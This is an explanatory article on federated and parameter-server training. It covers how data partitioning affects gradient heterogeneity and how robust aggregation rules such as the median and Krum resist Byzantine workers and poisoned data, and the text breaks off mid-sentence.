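# Federated learning and parameter-server training: who holds the data, and what random partitioning changes about attacks on training

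## Who holds the data and who assigns the work

Distributed training uses many computers to fit one machine-learning model. It has two main forms. In data-centre training, a single operator holds the whole dataset and gives portions of it to the machines in a cluster. In federated learning, the phones, hospitals or banks where the examples originate keep them and send out only the results of calculations on them. Both forms can use the same algorithm, but they differ in how much the operator can check and rearrange, and therefore in how much harm a faulty machine or a deliberately corrupted example can do to the finished model.

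### One round of training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on a given example. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. Stochastic gradient descent saves time by estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples.

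An average over examples is easy to divide among machines. Call the machine that keeps the current parameters the parameter server, or server for short, and the machines that compute gradients the workers (much writing on federated learning calls them clients). Suppose there are N examples and n workers, with m examples each. In round t the server sends the parameters w(t) to the workers. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its examples, or on a batch of k of them, and sends it back. The server then averages the gradients and takes a step:

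w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. If the workers hold unequal amounts of data, the server can weight each gradient by that worker's share of the N examples. The weighted sum equals the gradient over the whole dataset if every worker takes part and uses all its examples.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how the examples reached the workers. *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with the Parameter Server* (Li, Andersen and colleagues, 2014) describes a data-centre system in which a scheduler first orders every worker to load part of the training data, and then the rounds begin. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, gives a template in which each round instead begins with the server sampling from the workers that meet some condition, such as phones that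 are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen phones download the parameters and a training program, and run the program on whatever their owners have typed or photographed. The server collects the results, perhaps without waiting for the slowest phones, and updates the model.

Phones also tend to do more work per round. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) expected upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, so they looked for ways to train in fewer rounds. In their algorithm, Federated Averaging, each worker takes many gradient steps on its own data and returns the resulting model, and the server averages the models. A worker with 600 examples that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it returns its model.

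Whether averaging whole models works can depend on how they were initialised. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images each. Their average was bad when the two started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. In Federated Averaging, the server sends out one common model at the start of every round, so the models it averages always start from the same parameters.

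### The data centre, the organisation and the phone

Federated learning covers two cases. In the cross-silo case, the workers are organisations, such as hospitals, or data centres in different regions. In the cross-device case, they are phones and other small devices. Avent and colleagues compared both with training in a data centre, and the entries below summarise the part of their comparison that is relevant to attacks.

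| | Data centre | Cross-silo federated | Cross-device federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | One operator, centrally | Each organisation stores its own | Each device stores its own |
| Who can read the data | Any worker can read any part | Only the organisation; the server never sees raw data | Only the device; the server never sees raw data |
| Reshuffling | The operator can repartition freely | The partition is fixed | The partition is fixed |
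| Typical number of workers | 1 to 1,000 | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| Availability | Nearly all workers, nearly always | Nearly all workers, nearly always | A fraction at any time; 5% or more of a round's participants drop out |
| Identity | The server can address each worker by name | The server can address each worker by name | No identifiers; a worker will probably take part only once |

The rows on reading and reshuffling matter most for what follows. An operator who can read all the data can give the same batch to two machines and compare the results, or move a batch to another machine in the next round. A federated server can't do either while the raw data stay with the clients.

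The two federated cases differ mainly in how much influence one participant has. A phone-based application typically draws 50 to 5,000 devices per round from a population of at least a million, over 500 to 10,000 rounds, so a given phone may never be selected twice. A hospital in a federation of ten may supply a tenth of the average in every round. Avent and colleagues accordingly judge that an attacker with one worker may have an insignificant effect among phones but an enormous one among organisations. However, a server that cannot tell phones apart also cannot track any phone's past behaviour, while ten hospitals know each other's identities and have probably signed a contract.

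Organisations, unlike phones, can also hold different facts about the same people. A bank and a shop in the same town may have the same customers, but each has only some columns of the data table and neither has a complete row. Most published attacks and defences assume the simpler division, in which every worker holds whole examples.

### Where the two settings come from

Engineers built parameter servers to train bigger models faster. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), Dean, Corrado and colleagues at Google divided the training data into subsets, ran a copy of the model on each, and let the copies exchange updates through a parameter server. The server was spread over many machines, so with ten machines, each would store and update a tenth of the parameters. The copies did not wait for one another, so the parameters had often changed by the time a gradient computed from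 them arrived. The group had little theoretical basis for thinking this was safe, but it worked, and they trained a network with more than a billion parameters.

Two years later, Li and colleagues called their own system the third generation. It used replication and quick recovery to handle failures. Over three months in one large internet company's cluster, 7.8% of jobs that used about 100 machine-hours failed, as did 24.7% of those that used about 10,000, mostly because other work pre-empted them or machines were lost. Replication and quick recovery suit machines that stop. Machines that keep running but return wrong results are a different problem, and in 2017 Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that distributed learning frameworks had largely ignored it.

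McMahan and colleagues, mostly at Google, developed federated learning to train models for keyboards and photo software on private data that users would not want to upload, including passwords. They named it after the "loose federation of participating devices" that does the training. They noted that it gives up a usual assumption of distributed training algorithms, that examples are assigned to workers uniformly at random, which makes each worker's expected loss equal to the loss over the whole dataset. In federated learning, a phone holds only its own user's messages, so its loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the loss over everyone's data.

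The term soon spread beyond phones. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles et al., 2021) lists Google's and Apple's keyboards alongside a drug-discovery consortium and a bank's money-laundering detection.

### Large training runs without a central server

In 2018, *Stanza*, a paper on speeding up distributed training, called the parameter server the de facto solution. Large runs today seldom use a separate machine as a parameter server. In *Revisiting Parameter Server in LLM Post-Training*, Wan, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute the change to dense clusters of identical GPUs with fast links, where the GPUs can combine gradients more efficiently among themselves. The GPUs do this through collective operations, in which every GPU in a group takes part. The simplest such operation for combining gradients is all-reduce, which *ZipCCL* (2026) describes as averaging the gradients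 across all copies of the model. Every copy can then make the same update.

Very large models do not fit on one GPU, so developers often train them with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the parameters. Before computing a layer, the GPUs assemble its full parameters from the slices (all-gather), and they discard the full copy after use. Once they have the layer's gradients, they add them up so that each GPU receives the total for its own slice (reduce-scatter) and updates that slice. Each GPU is therefore both the server for its slice and a worker for the examples it has received. Wan and colleagues describe the scheme as a decentralised parameter server.

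Two recent technical reports describe related arrangements at large scale. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training A.X K2, a language model, on 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 70 days, with the optimiser's state (the stored quantities that the update step needs) split across the GPUs that process different data. The model's predecessor, A.X K1, used 1,024 and later 1,536 H200 GPUs over about 73 days, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). In both runs, several GPUs held successive layers of a single copy of the model, so not every GPU counts as a separate worker.

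The cluster no longer has a separate server, but somebody still decides which examples go to which GPU. Wang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a single curator distributes the data for some purpose, such as balancing the load or making the workers' data more alike. These purposes can conflict. Texts vary greatly in length, and the computation needed to process one grows roughly with the square of its length, so GPUs with short texts wait for GPUs with long ones. Wan and colleagues measured idle times of up to 50%, and part of their remedy is to divide the examples solely to equalise computation. That is sensible, but it is not uniform random assignment, which a data-centre operator can choose but does not get automatically.

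### Data holder and machine owner

In data-centre training, the operator can have the data without owning the machines, or the reverse, though accounts of such training tend to treat the two as one fact.

| | The operator controls the machines | Other parties control the machines |
|---|---|---|
| The operator holds the data, or the data are public | Ordinary data-centre training | Pooled or volunteer training on public data |
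| Each worker keeps its own data | One company that may not move records between its regions | Federated learning among phones or separate organisations |

Most discussion of federated learning concerns the bottom-right case, where the operator cannot trust the machines or the data on them, which it has not seen. The bottom-left case is less familiar, but Avent and colleagues mention an example: companies that cannot centralise their own data across regions. Such a company has the uneven data of federated learning but no untrusted participants.

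The top right falls between the two settings. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) considers small research groups that cannot afford a large cluster and pool their computers to train on public data. As with phones in a federation, any member can ruin the run by sending incorrect updates, deliberately or by mistake. But because the data are public, any other member can audit an update by fetching the same batch and repeating the calculation. A company that rents strangers' machines to train on confidential records has a harder problem, because it discloses records with every batch it sends out for computing or checking.

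The group's protocol has no central server because the group considers it too slow to pass every update through a trusted machine when models have billions of parameters. Avent and colleagues exclude such peer-to-peer schemes from their definition of federated learning. Even without a server, the machines must still combine their updates by some rule, so its absence matters less for attacks than it may seem.

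The grid also leaves out who produced the examples. A video platform that stores all its viewing records and runs all its own computers belongs in the top left, but its users produced every record. Owning the machines doesn't stop people from fabricating activity. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how easily they can do so by citing Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

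### Byzantine workers and poisoned examples

A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether through a fault or malice. The term comes from distributed systems and deliberately describes a worst case. Analyses usually assume that up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, without specifying which, and often that these workers know the honest workers' gradients and can act together. A guarantee that holds under these assumptions also covers accidental faults, such as a broken memory chip.

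The aggregation rule is the function the server uses to combine the workers' updates into one. In the round above it was the mean. Blanchard and colleagues proved that neither the mean nor any other linear combination tolerates even one Byzantine worker. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter and two honest workers send gradients of 1.0 and 1.2. A third worker can make the average −5 by sending −17.2, and it can produce any other average the same way. The median of the same three values is 1.0.

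In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts training examples, but the computation on them is still done correctly. The attacker might relabel pictures of green cars as birds, or post thousands of invented reviews. In each round, a worker with poisoned data receives the parameters, computes the true gradient on the false examples and sends the result. A Byzantine worker in its place could make up the same examples, compute the same gradient and send it, and the server would train an identical model. Byzantine workers can therefore achieve anything that poisoned data can achieve through the same set of workers, so a defence that withstands any f Byzantine workers also withstands poisoned data confined to f workers.

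A worker with poisoned data cannot, in general, imitate a Byzantine worker, which can send anything, because the poisoned worker can only send what some set of examples would produce. In logistic regression, a simple method for yes-or-no prediction, the gradient on one example is the example's feature vector multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. If the software limits feature vectors to length 1, no poisoned dataset of any size yields an average gradient longer than 1, while a Byzantine worker can send one of length a million. Avent and colleagues conjectured that attacks on updates are provably stronger than attacks on data, but knew of no formal statement of this.

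Farhadkhani and colleagues later proved that, under two assumptions, poisoned data and false gradients are equally strong attacks in personalised federated learning, where each user trains their own model and a penalty ties it to a shared one. The assumptions are that losses are convex (no false minima to get stuck in) and that the system learns any user's preferred model once that user supplies enough data. Under the second assumption, an attacker who supplies enough data can make their own model settle almost anywhere, and that model determines the gradient the server receives. So for any attack whose false gradients converge to a fixed value, there is poisoned data that brings the shared model arbitrarily close to the same place. The proof does not extend to ordinary training of deep networks, whose losses are not convex, so in that case it is safer to assume that a Byzantine worker is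 a greater threat than a worker with poisoned data.

Besides strength, an attacker cares about avoiding detection. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that a poisoner can hand over the entire dataset and prove that every computation on it was correct. How much this helps the attacker depends on who assigned the data. If the server assigned the examples, a gradient computed on any others is wrong, and repeating the computation exposes it. A federated server does not know which examples a worker should have, so it may be unable to tell an invented dataset from an unusual user's real one.

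Comparing the attacks worker for worker does not settle which is worse in practice because, as Avent and colleagues observe, an attacker may be able to poison the data of many more workers than they could take over. The problem is worse in a data centre, where poisoned examples enter the common store before the data is divided among workers. Random partitioning can then put a few poisoned examples on every machine, and a guarantee against f bad workers out of n no longer applies when all n hold poisoned data.

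## What random assignment does to honest workers' gradients

Honest workers send different gradients because they compute on different examples. The more these gradients differ, the further a Byzantine worker can move its false gradient from them without standing out. Some of the variation comes from the random choice of batch, and some comes from lasting differences between the workers' data. When data is assigned to workers at random, almost all of the variation comes from the choice of batch, and a larger batch can reduce it.

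### Heterogeneity and noise

Fix the model's parameters and suppose for now that all n workers are honest and hold m examples each, so that N = nm. Each example j has its own gradient hⱼ. Write Gᵢ for the average gradient over worker i's examples and G for the average over all N. Three quantities describe the spread, with |·| standing for the length of a vector:

- S², the total variance, is the average of |hⱼ − G|² over all examples.
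- ζ², the heterogeneity, is the average of |Gᵢ − G|² over the workers.
- σ², the gradient noise, is the average of |hⱼ − Gᵢ|² over all examples, where i is the worker that holds example j.

They satisfy a simple identity:

S² = ζ² + σ²

To see why, write hⱼ − G as (hⱼ − Gᵢ) + (Gᵢ − G) and square it. This gives the two squares plus twice the product of the brackets. Now add up the products over one worker's examples. The second bracket is the same for all of them, and the first brackets sum to zero because Gᵢ is the mean of that worker's gradients. The products therefore vanish, and averaging the squares over all examples gives the identity. (If the shares are unequal, it still holds as long as each worker counts in proportion to its number of examples.)

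S² doesn't depend on which worker holds which example, so changing the split only moves variance between ζ² and σ². ζ² ranges from zero, when all workers have the same average gradient, to S², when each worker's examples all have the same gradient.

Papers use the same letters in slightly different ways. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use ζ² as an upper limit on the average squared distance for all parameter values. Wang and colleagues use ζ to limit the largest distance of any worker, which can be much larger than the average.

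### How much heterogeneity a random split leaves

If the server shuffles the dataset and deals m examples to each worker, each worker's share is a random sample without replacement. *Random Reshuffling* (2020), a paper on training with shuffled data, proves a lemma on how far the mean of such a sample falls from the mean of the whole dataset.

Subtract G from every gradient, so that the N deviations sum to zero. One randomly drawn deviation has expected squared length S². Two different draws are slightly negatively related, because taking an example with a large deviation in one direction leaves fewer of its kind behind. Call the expected dot product of two draws c. The sum of all N deviations has length zero, so 0 = N·S² + N(N−1)·c, which gives c = −S²/(N−1). The sum of m draws therefore has expected squared length m·S² − m(m−1)·S²/(N−1). Dividing by m² turns the sum into a mean:

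expected ζ² = (S²/m) · (N − m)/(N − 1)

This value is the same for every worker, so it is also the expected average over workers. The factor S²/m is the variance of an average of m independent draws. The second factor corrects for drawing without replacement and is close to 1 when there are many workers.

Heterogeneity therefore depends mostly on the size of each worker's share. If an operator spreads the same dataset over twice as many machines, each share halves and the heterogeneity roughly doubles. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, report measurements that fit this, although they compared labels, not gradients. They split Tiny-ImageNet, a set of labelled images, at random among 5, 10 and 20 workers and measured how much the mix of classes differed between pairs of workers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical mixes, was 0.003,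 0.005 and 0.010, so it about doubled each time the shares halved.

### A thousand numbers on ten workers

In a simple example, the training data is 1,000 numbers, 600 of them +1 and 400 of them −1. The model is a single number θ, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The gradient on one example is θ − x, and the average gradient is θ − 0.2, so training should bring θ to 0.2, the mean of the data. The distance between two examples' gradients doesn't depend on θ, so S² stays at 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 throughout training.

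Ten workers receive 100 numbers each. If the server deals them at random, the formula gives

expected ζ² = (0.96/100) · (900/999) ≈ 0.0086

and the remaining 0.951 is noise within the workers. A typical worker holds somewhere between 55 and 65 copies of +1, and its average gradient is off by about 0.09.

If the same numbers are split by value instead, the correct gradient doesn't change, but six workers hold only +1 and the other four hold only −1. The six compute θ − 1, which is 0.8 too low, and the four compute θ + 1, which is 1.2 too high. All the variance now lies between workers, and the average squared error, ζ², is (6 · 0.64 + 4 · 1.44)/10 = 0.96, which is 111 times its value under the random split.

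Workers usually compute on a batch of k examples and not on their whole share. A batch gradient misses G for two unrelated reasons, the worker's lasting offset and the luck of the batch, so its expected squared error is

ζ² + σ²/k

This is exact if the worker may draw the same example twice. If it draws without repeats, the noise term is also multiplied by (m − k)/(m − 1), so it disappears when the batch covers the whole share. The table gives the squared error for draws without repeats.

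| Batch size k | Random split | Split by value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.0086 | 0.96 |

When each batch has one example, the way the server splits the data does not affect the size of a worker's error. Random assignment helps only when workers average over more examples. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers: larger batches make workers' gradients more similar if the workers hold similar data, but not if the data are split by class.

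### When heterogeneity does harm

Heterogeneity does not harm a plain average of honest gradients. The workers' offsets Gᵢ − G sum to zero, so they cancel when every worker reports and the server takes the mean. In the split by value, the mean of ten gradients is exactly right even if each worker uses only one number. The random split does worse, with an expected squared error of about 0.095 for batches of one, because the random errors from ten separate draws do not cancel exactly.

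The cancellation fails if some workers are missing. Suppose five of the ten workers, chosen at random, report gradients over their full shares. The sampling formula, now applied to workers instead of examples, gives the mean a squared error of (ζ²/5) · (5/9). That is about 0.107 for the split by value and 0.001 for the random split. A phone application always has missing workers, because only a tiny fraction of its phones report in each round.

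Long stretches of local training also do harm, because in Federated Averaging a worker's model drifts towards the worker's own data between reports. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on this drift for convex losses and small enough steps. After at most τ local steps with learning rate η, the expected squared distance between a worker's model and the average model is at most 18τ²η²ζ² + 4τη²σ², where ζ is their worst-worker measure of heterogeneity and σ measures gradient noise. Doubling the number of local steps doubles the noise term but quadruples the heterogeneity term, because a constant offset pushes the model the same way at every step, while noise partly cancels.

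The third problem concerns attacks. A server that expects Byzantine workers cannot use the mean of the gradients, and many of the alternatives rely on finding a typical worker. In the split by value, no worker is typical of the whole, and the median of the ten gradients is θ − 1.

### One deal or many

A data-centre operator can randomly assign the examples to workers once and leave them in place, or collect and reassign them during training. A single random assignment leaves each worker with a small, fixed offset. A worker that happens to receive 65 copies of +1 has a mean of 0.3 and sends a full-share gradient that is 0.1 too low in every round, so averaging its messages over 100 rounds doesn't reduce the error.

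If the server randomly reassigns the data before every round, the same worker gets too many +1s in some rounds and too few in others, so its offset becomes noise that tends to average out. Over 100 rounds, the squared error of its average message falls from 0.0086 to 0.000086, a typical error of less than 0.01. Repeated assignment therefore gives a clearer standard of honest behaviour to anyone who judges workers by their record over many rounds. Under a single assignment, some honest workers will look slightly but persistently odd.

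Common practice lies between the two. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Shuffling*, describe operators who shuffle the dataset, divide it evenly among the machines and train for one epoch (one pass through the data). The operators then either reshuffle and redivide the whole dataset (global shuffling) or have each machine reorder the examples it already has (local shuffling). Local shuffling saves communication, and it is a single deal in the sense used here because no example changes machine.

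Meng and colleagues' guarantees are weaker for local shuffling than for global shuffling. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, a term of about (log N)/N in the error bound becomes n times larger, so its denominator is the size of one worker's share instead of the size of the dataset. In their experiments, local and global shuffling did equally well on logistic regression, which converged within a single epoch. Global shuffling was faster on a small neural network that classified photographs.

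Larger experiments suggest that the difference is often too small to matter. In *Why Globally Re-shuffle?*, Nguyen, Trahay and colleagues (2022) trained networks on supercomputers whose machines could not each store the full dataset, using up to 2,048 GPUs on one system and 4,096 nodes on another. In most of their runs, local shuffling matched the accuracy of global shuffling, even with 1,024 workers, and made training up to five times faster. Their theoretical analysis had suggested that the loss from local shuffling would dominate, so its bounds appear to be pessimistic.

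One exception was ImageNet-1K, a standard set of labelled photographs, where local shuffling ended 10% behind. Having each worker exchange 30% of its share with other workers before every epoch recovered the lost accuracy. Such exchanges don't have to add much traffic. When 512 workers train on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset and exchange 10% of their shares, each worker sends and receives about 225 MiB per epoch and reads 2 GiB from its own storage.

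These experiments measured accuracy with honest workers and plain averaging, the case in which the offsets cancel. They provide little evidence about how much harm a lasting offset does when the server also has to identify dishonest workers.

### What random assignment does not do

The formula assumes that the server assigns examples to workers individually. Large datasets often pack many examples into one file, and the server may assign whole files instead. If the 1,000 numbers sit in ten files of 100 equal values, assigning the files at random gives each worker one file and a ζ² of 0.96, the same as if the operator had deliberately split the data by value. The operator therefore has to mix examples across files first. Meng and colleagues show that a biased shuffle doesn't change the speed of convergence if the bias is small enough.

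Random assignment also does not make a worker use the examples it receives. Everything above describes workers that compute what the server asked for. A Byzantine worker can ignore its share, and ζ² does not limit what it sends. Random assignment helps the server because honest workers' gradients on large random batches should lie close together.

Honest workers' gradients can also be close to one another and still be wrong. If someone changes 100 of the −1s to +1 before the data is assigned, the mean of the data rises to 0.4. All ten workers then agree, to within about 0.09, on a gradient that is wrong by 0.2. Random assignment determines which workers compute on the false examples but doesn't remove them.

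### How experiments imitate federated data

Federated servers cannot shuffle data between workers, so researchers need datasets with realistic differences between workers. Because few such datasets exist, most experiments deliberately split an ordinary dataset unevenly.

The crudest method is to split by class, as with the ±1 numbers. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, mentions versions in which each worker holds only one or two classes. It also lists Dirichlet splits among the most widely used methods. For each worker, the researcher draws a random mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions, and then assigns the worker examples in those proportions. A parameter α controls how uneven the split is. When α is very large, every worker's mix is close to that of the whole dataset, and when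 α is close to zero, each worker has data from almost only one class. The survey describes values from 0.1 to 0.5 as highly skewed.

For the ±1 numbers, if the shares are large and the draws centre on the overall 60:40 mix, the expected ζ² is about 0.96/(1 + α). This gives 0.87 for α = 0.1, 0.64 for α = 0.5 and 0.48 for α = 1, so even at α = 1 half the variance lies between workers. These figures don't carry over directly from paper to paper, because conventions differ. Siomos and colleagues draw a mix of classes for each worker, while *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) draws a split across workers for each class.

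These splits capture only one way that real workers' data differ, the mix of labels. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues note that workers may also hold very different amounts of data, or attach different labels to the same input, as when people in two regions finish the same sentence differently. Splitting a single labelled dataset can't reproduce conflicting labels unless the dataset already contains them. Kairouz and colleagues thought real datasets probably mix several of these effects, and they called describing how real workers' data differ an important open question.

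Siomos and colleagues found that a label-based split can miss large differences between workers' pictures. They compared a label-based Dirichlet split of Tiny-ImageNet (α = 0.1) with one that ignored labels and grouped pictures by visual similarity, using a pretrained vision model. With five workers, the two splits were about equally uneven in their labels, with divergences of 0.56 and 0.63, but the grouped split scored 13 times as high on a measure of how much the pictures themselves differed. A more uneven split isn't necessarily more realistic, and differences in the data affect training only if they change the gradients. Siomos and colleagues note, for example, that rotating some workers' pictures typically makes training only slightly harder.

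Dirichlet splits also need one class label per example, which rules out tasks such as translation or outlining the objects in a picture.

Wang and colleagues, many of whom worked on Google's federated systems, advise using splits by class mainly to study extreme cases. They consider Dirichlet splits more realistic, but note that these generate all workers' data by the same random process, which may not suit a population of dissimilar users. In their experience, production data are highly heterogeneous, and the most important choice in a simulation is how to group examples into imaginary users. They also recommend pooling all the workers' examples, redistributing them at random and repeating the experiment, a control that is possible only in simulation. Any change in the result is then due to heterogeneity.

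If a dataset records who produced each example, researchers can divide it among workers by source. In FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, each worker gets the writing of one person. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) uses retinal images grouped by clinic or hospital, so the workers differ in their cameras, patients and procedures. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, recommends such natural splits wherever they exist, alongside a Dirichlet split as a controlled comparison. With the Dirichlet split, researchers can raise the heterogeneity step by step to find the level at which a method fails, which they can't do with a natural split because the dataset fixes its heterogeneity.

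## Robust aggregation when honest workers hold similar data

Since a single Byzantine worker can set a plain average to any value, a server that expects one needs a different aggregation rule.

Suppose the ±1 numbers from the earlier example are dealt at random to ten workers, with the model at θ = 0, where the correct gradient is −0.2. Eight honest workers send −0.34, −0.28, −0.24, −0.22, −0.20, −0.16, −0.10 and −0.06, a plausible draw that happens to average exactly −0.2. The other two are Byzantine and send +1,000 each. The mean of all ten is 199.84, so the next step moves θ in the wrong direction, about a thousand times as far as the correct step would have.

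The two false values are easy to spot among the ten because random assignment has put all the honest ones within 0.14 of the correct gradient. Robust aggregation rules rely on this clustering. The most direct method is to examine every group of n − f gradients, find the group with the smallest diameter and average its gradients. There are 45 such groups for ten workers with two Byzantine, but about 17 trillion for a hundred workers with ten Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues rejected the method because it required too much computation.

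### Four cheaper rules

**Coordinate-wise median.** For each parameter separately, the server takes the middle one of the n workers' values.

**Trimmed mean.** For each parameter, the server discards a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. The fraction must be at least f/n, so the operator must know an upper limit on the number of Byzantine workers.

The server approximates the **geometric median**, the point with the smallest total distance to all n gradients. It does this iteratively because no formula gives the point exactly. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Minimizing the total squared distance would instead give the mean.

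In **Krum**, a rule from Blanchard and colleagues, the server scores each gradient it receives by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps only the gradient with the lowest score.

| Rule | Result on the ten gradients | Server's work for d parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 199.84 | about n·d |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.18 | about n·d |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | −0.163 | about n·log n·d |
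| Geometric median | anywhere from −0.20 to −0.16 | about n·d for each correction |
| Krum | −0.22 | about n²·(d + log n) |

Krum requires the most computation when there are many workers, because the server compares the vectors from every pair of workers. A thousand workers require about half a million comparisons, each between two vectors with one entry per model parameter.

Limiting the score to near neighbours matters because Byzantine workers can help each other. Suppose the server scored each gradient by its total squared distance to all the others. One attacker could send 1,000 and the other 110.9, which is then the mean of all ten values. The mean minimises the total squared distance to the ten values, so the server would choose 110.9. Krum counts only the six nearest neighbours. For 110.9, these are all honest values about 111 away, so it scores worse than any honest gradient.

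All the robust results in the table lie within the range of the honest values. A median always does when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, because there are too few false values to push it past every honest one. Once half are Byzantine, two equal groups can send two different gradients, and the server can't tell from the values which group is honest.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's output points, on average, roughly in the direction of the true gradient, which is a stronger guarantee than staying in the honest range. The proof requires n to exceed 2f + 2 and the honest workers' typical error to be small compared with the gradient. With two Byzantine workers out of ten, their formula limits that error to a sixth of the gradient's length. When workers use their full shares of the ±1 numbers, the typical error is 0.093, so the guarantee applies only while the gradient is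 longer than about 0.56, and it already fails to apply at θ = 0. Larger batches keep the guarantee in force for longer, because quadrupling the batch size halves the error, but the gradient still shrinks towards zero as training nears a minimum.

### How the error falls with data per worker

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, asked how close the finished model gets to the best possible one. In their setting every example comes independently from the same distribution, each worker keeps a fixed share of m examples, and a fraction α = f/n of the workers is Byzantine. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with curvature that never falls below some positive level), they proved that training with the coordinate-wise median ends at a distance from the best parameters of the order of

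α/√m + 1/√(nm) + 1/m

leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters.

The term α/√m comes from the attack. An honest worker's average over m examples typically has an error proportional to 1/√m, so false gradients can be off by about that much and still fall within the cluster of honest ones. Their effect on the result is proportional to the attackers' share, α. The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error of a dataset of N = nm examples, which remains even if every worker is honest. Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than the sum of these two terms.

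The last term, 1/m, arises because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. This difference shrinks as workers average over more examples, which makes their gradients less lopsided. The trimmed mean avoids this term, but its proof makes stricter assumptions about extreme gradients, and trimming more than necessary weakens the bound.

If the numbers of workers and attackers stay fixed, quadrupling the data per worker halves the attack term. Spreading the same data over more machines increases it. The table shows the three terms for a million examples and 10% Byzantine workers.

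| Workers | Examples per worker | α/√m | 1/√(nm) | 1/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With 100 workers, ten attackers add about as much error as the randomness in the data does. With 10,000 workers and the same proportion of attackers, the attackers add ten times as much error as the randomness does.

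These formulas are more useful for showing how the error scales than for guaranteeing a bound on a real network. The proof for the median requires the number of workers to exceed about four times the number of parameters, which no large model satisfies. The median can still work when this condition isn't met. Yin and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among 40 workers and trained a classifier with several thousand parameters. Two workers had false labels, with each digit y changed to 9 − y. Accuracy with the mean fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. This was a mild test, however, because the two workers computed true gradients on poisoned data and made no attempt to exploit the aggregation rules.

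Small batches can make these rules fail even without an attacker. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tested them on a set of digits in which each class was half as common as the one before. The data was divided at random among 16 honest workers, who each computed gradients on one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same class resemble each other, so the middle of the cluster was nearly always a gradient from one of the two most common classes. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum reached only 75% accuracy, which is the share of those two classes in the data. The trimmed mean did better because it averages many values. Larger batches fix the problem by mixing the classes within each worker's gradient. In their work on heterogeneous datasets, Karimireddy and colleagues tested the three failing rules on another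 imbalanced set of digits, divided at random among 20 honest workers, and all three came within about one percentage point of the mean's 98.8% accuracy.

### Errors small enough to hide

A competent attacker would send a plausible value instead of +1,000. Suppose the two Byzantine workers send −0.06, the highest honest value. The median and the trimmed mean stay at −0.18 and −0.163, because the false values still rank highest. Krum does worse than before, selecting −0.10, half the correct gradient, because the false values give that report close neighbours. The server can't reject −0.06 as impossible, since an honest worker sent it too.

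In one round, an error of 0.02 or 0.04 is no worse than the random error from sampling a batch. But sampling errors change direction from round to round and largely cancel, while the attackers can push the same way every time. If the workers draw fresh batches of ten from the ±1 data, their typical error is about 0.31. Two attackers who always send high values shift the median by about 0.1 on average, and training settles near θ = 0.1 instead of 0.2. On a flatter loss, the same shift moves the parameters further before the true gradient grows large enough to balance it.

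Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule that treats each round separately has this weakness. If a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine, then on some problems the final loss exceeds its minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of one worker's gradient and μ measures the curvature of the loss.

Two hypothetical training runs with ten workers each show why. In the first, all the workers are honest, and a fifth of the examples have a gradient of 5 while the rest have a gradient of 0. In a typical round, two workers each draw one of the unusual examples and send 5, so the correct average is 1. In the second run, every example has a gradient of 0, so the correct average is 0, but two Byzantine workers send 5 in every round. A server that uses only the ten numbers from one round receives two 5s and eight 0s in both cases, so it must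 give the same answer in both. After twenty rounds, a server that has recorded which worker sent each number can easily tell the runs apart, because in the second run the 5s always come from the same two workers.

### Making the hiding place smaller

The simplest way to use that history is worker momentum. Each worker keeps a running average vᵢ of its own gradients and sends this in place of the latest one:

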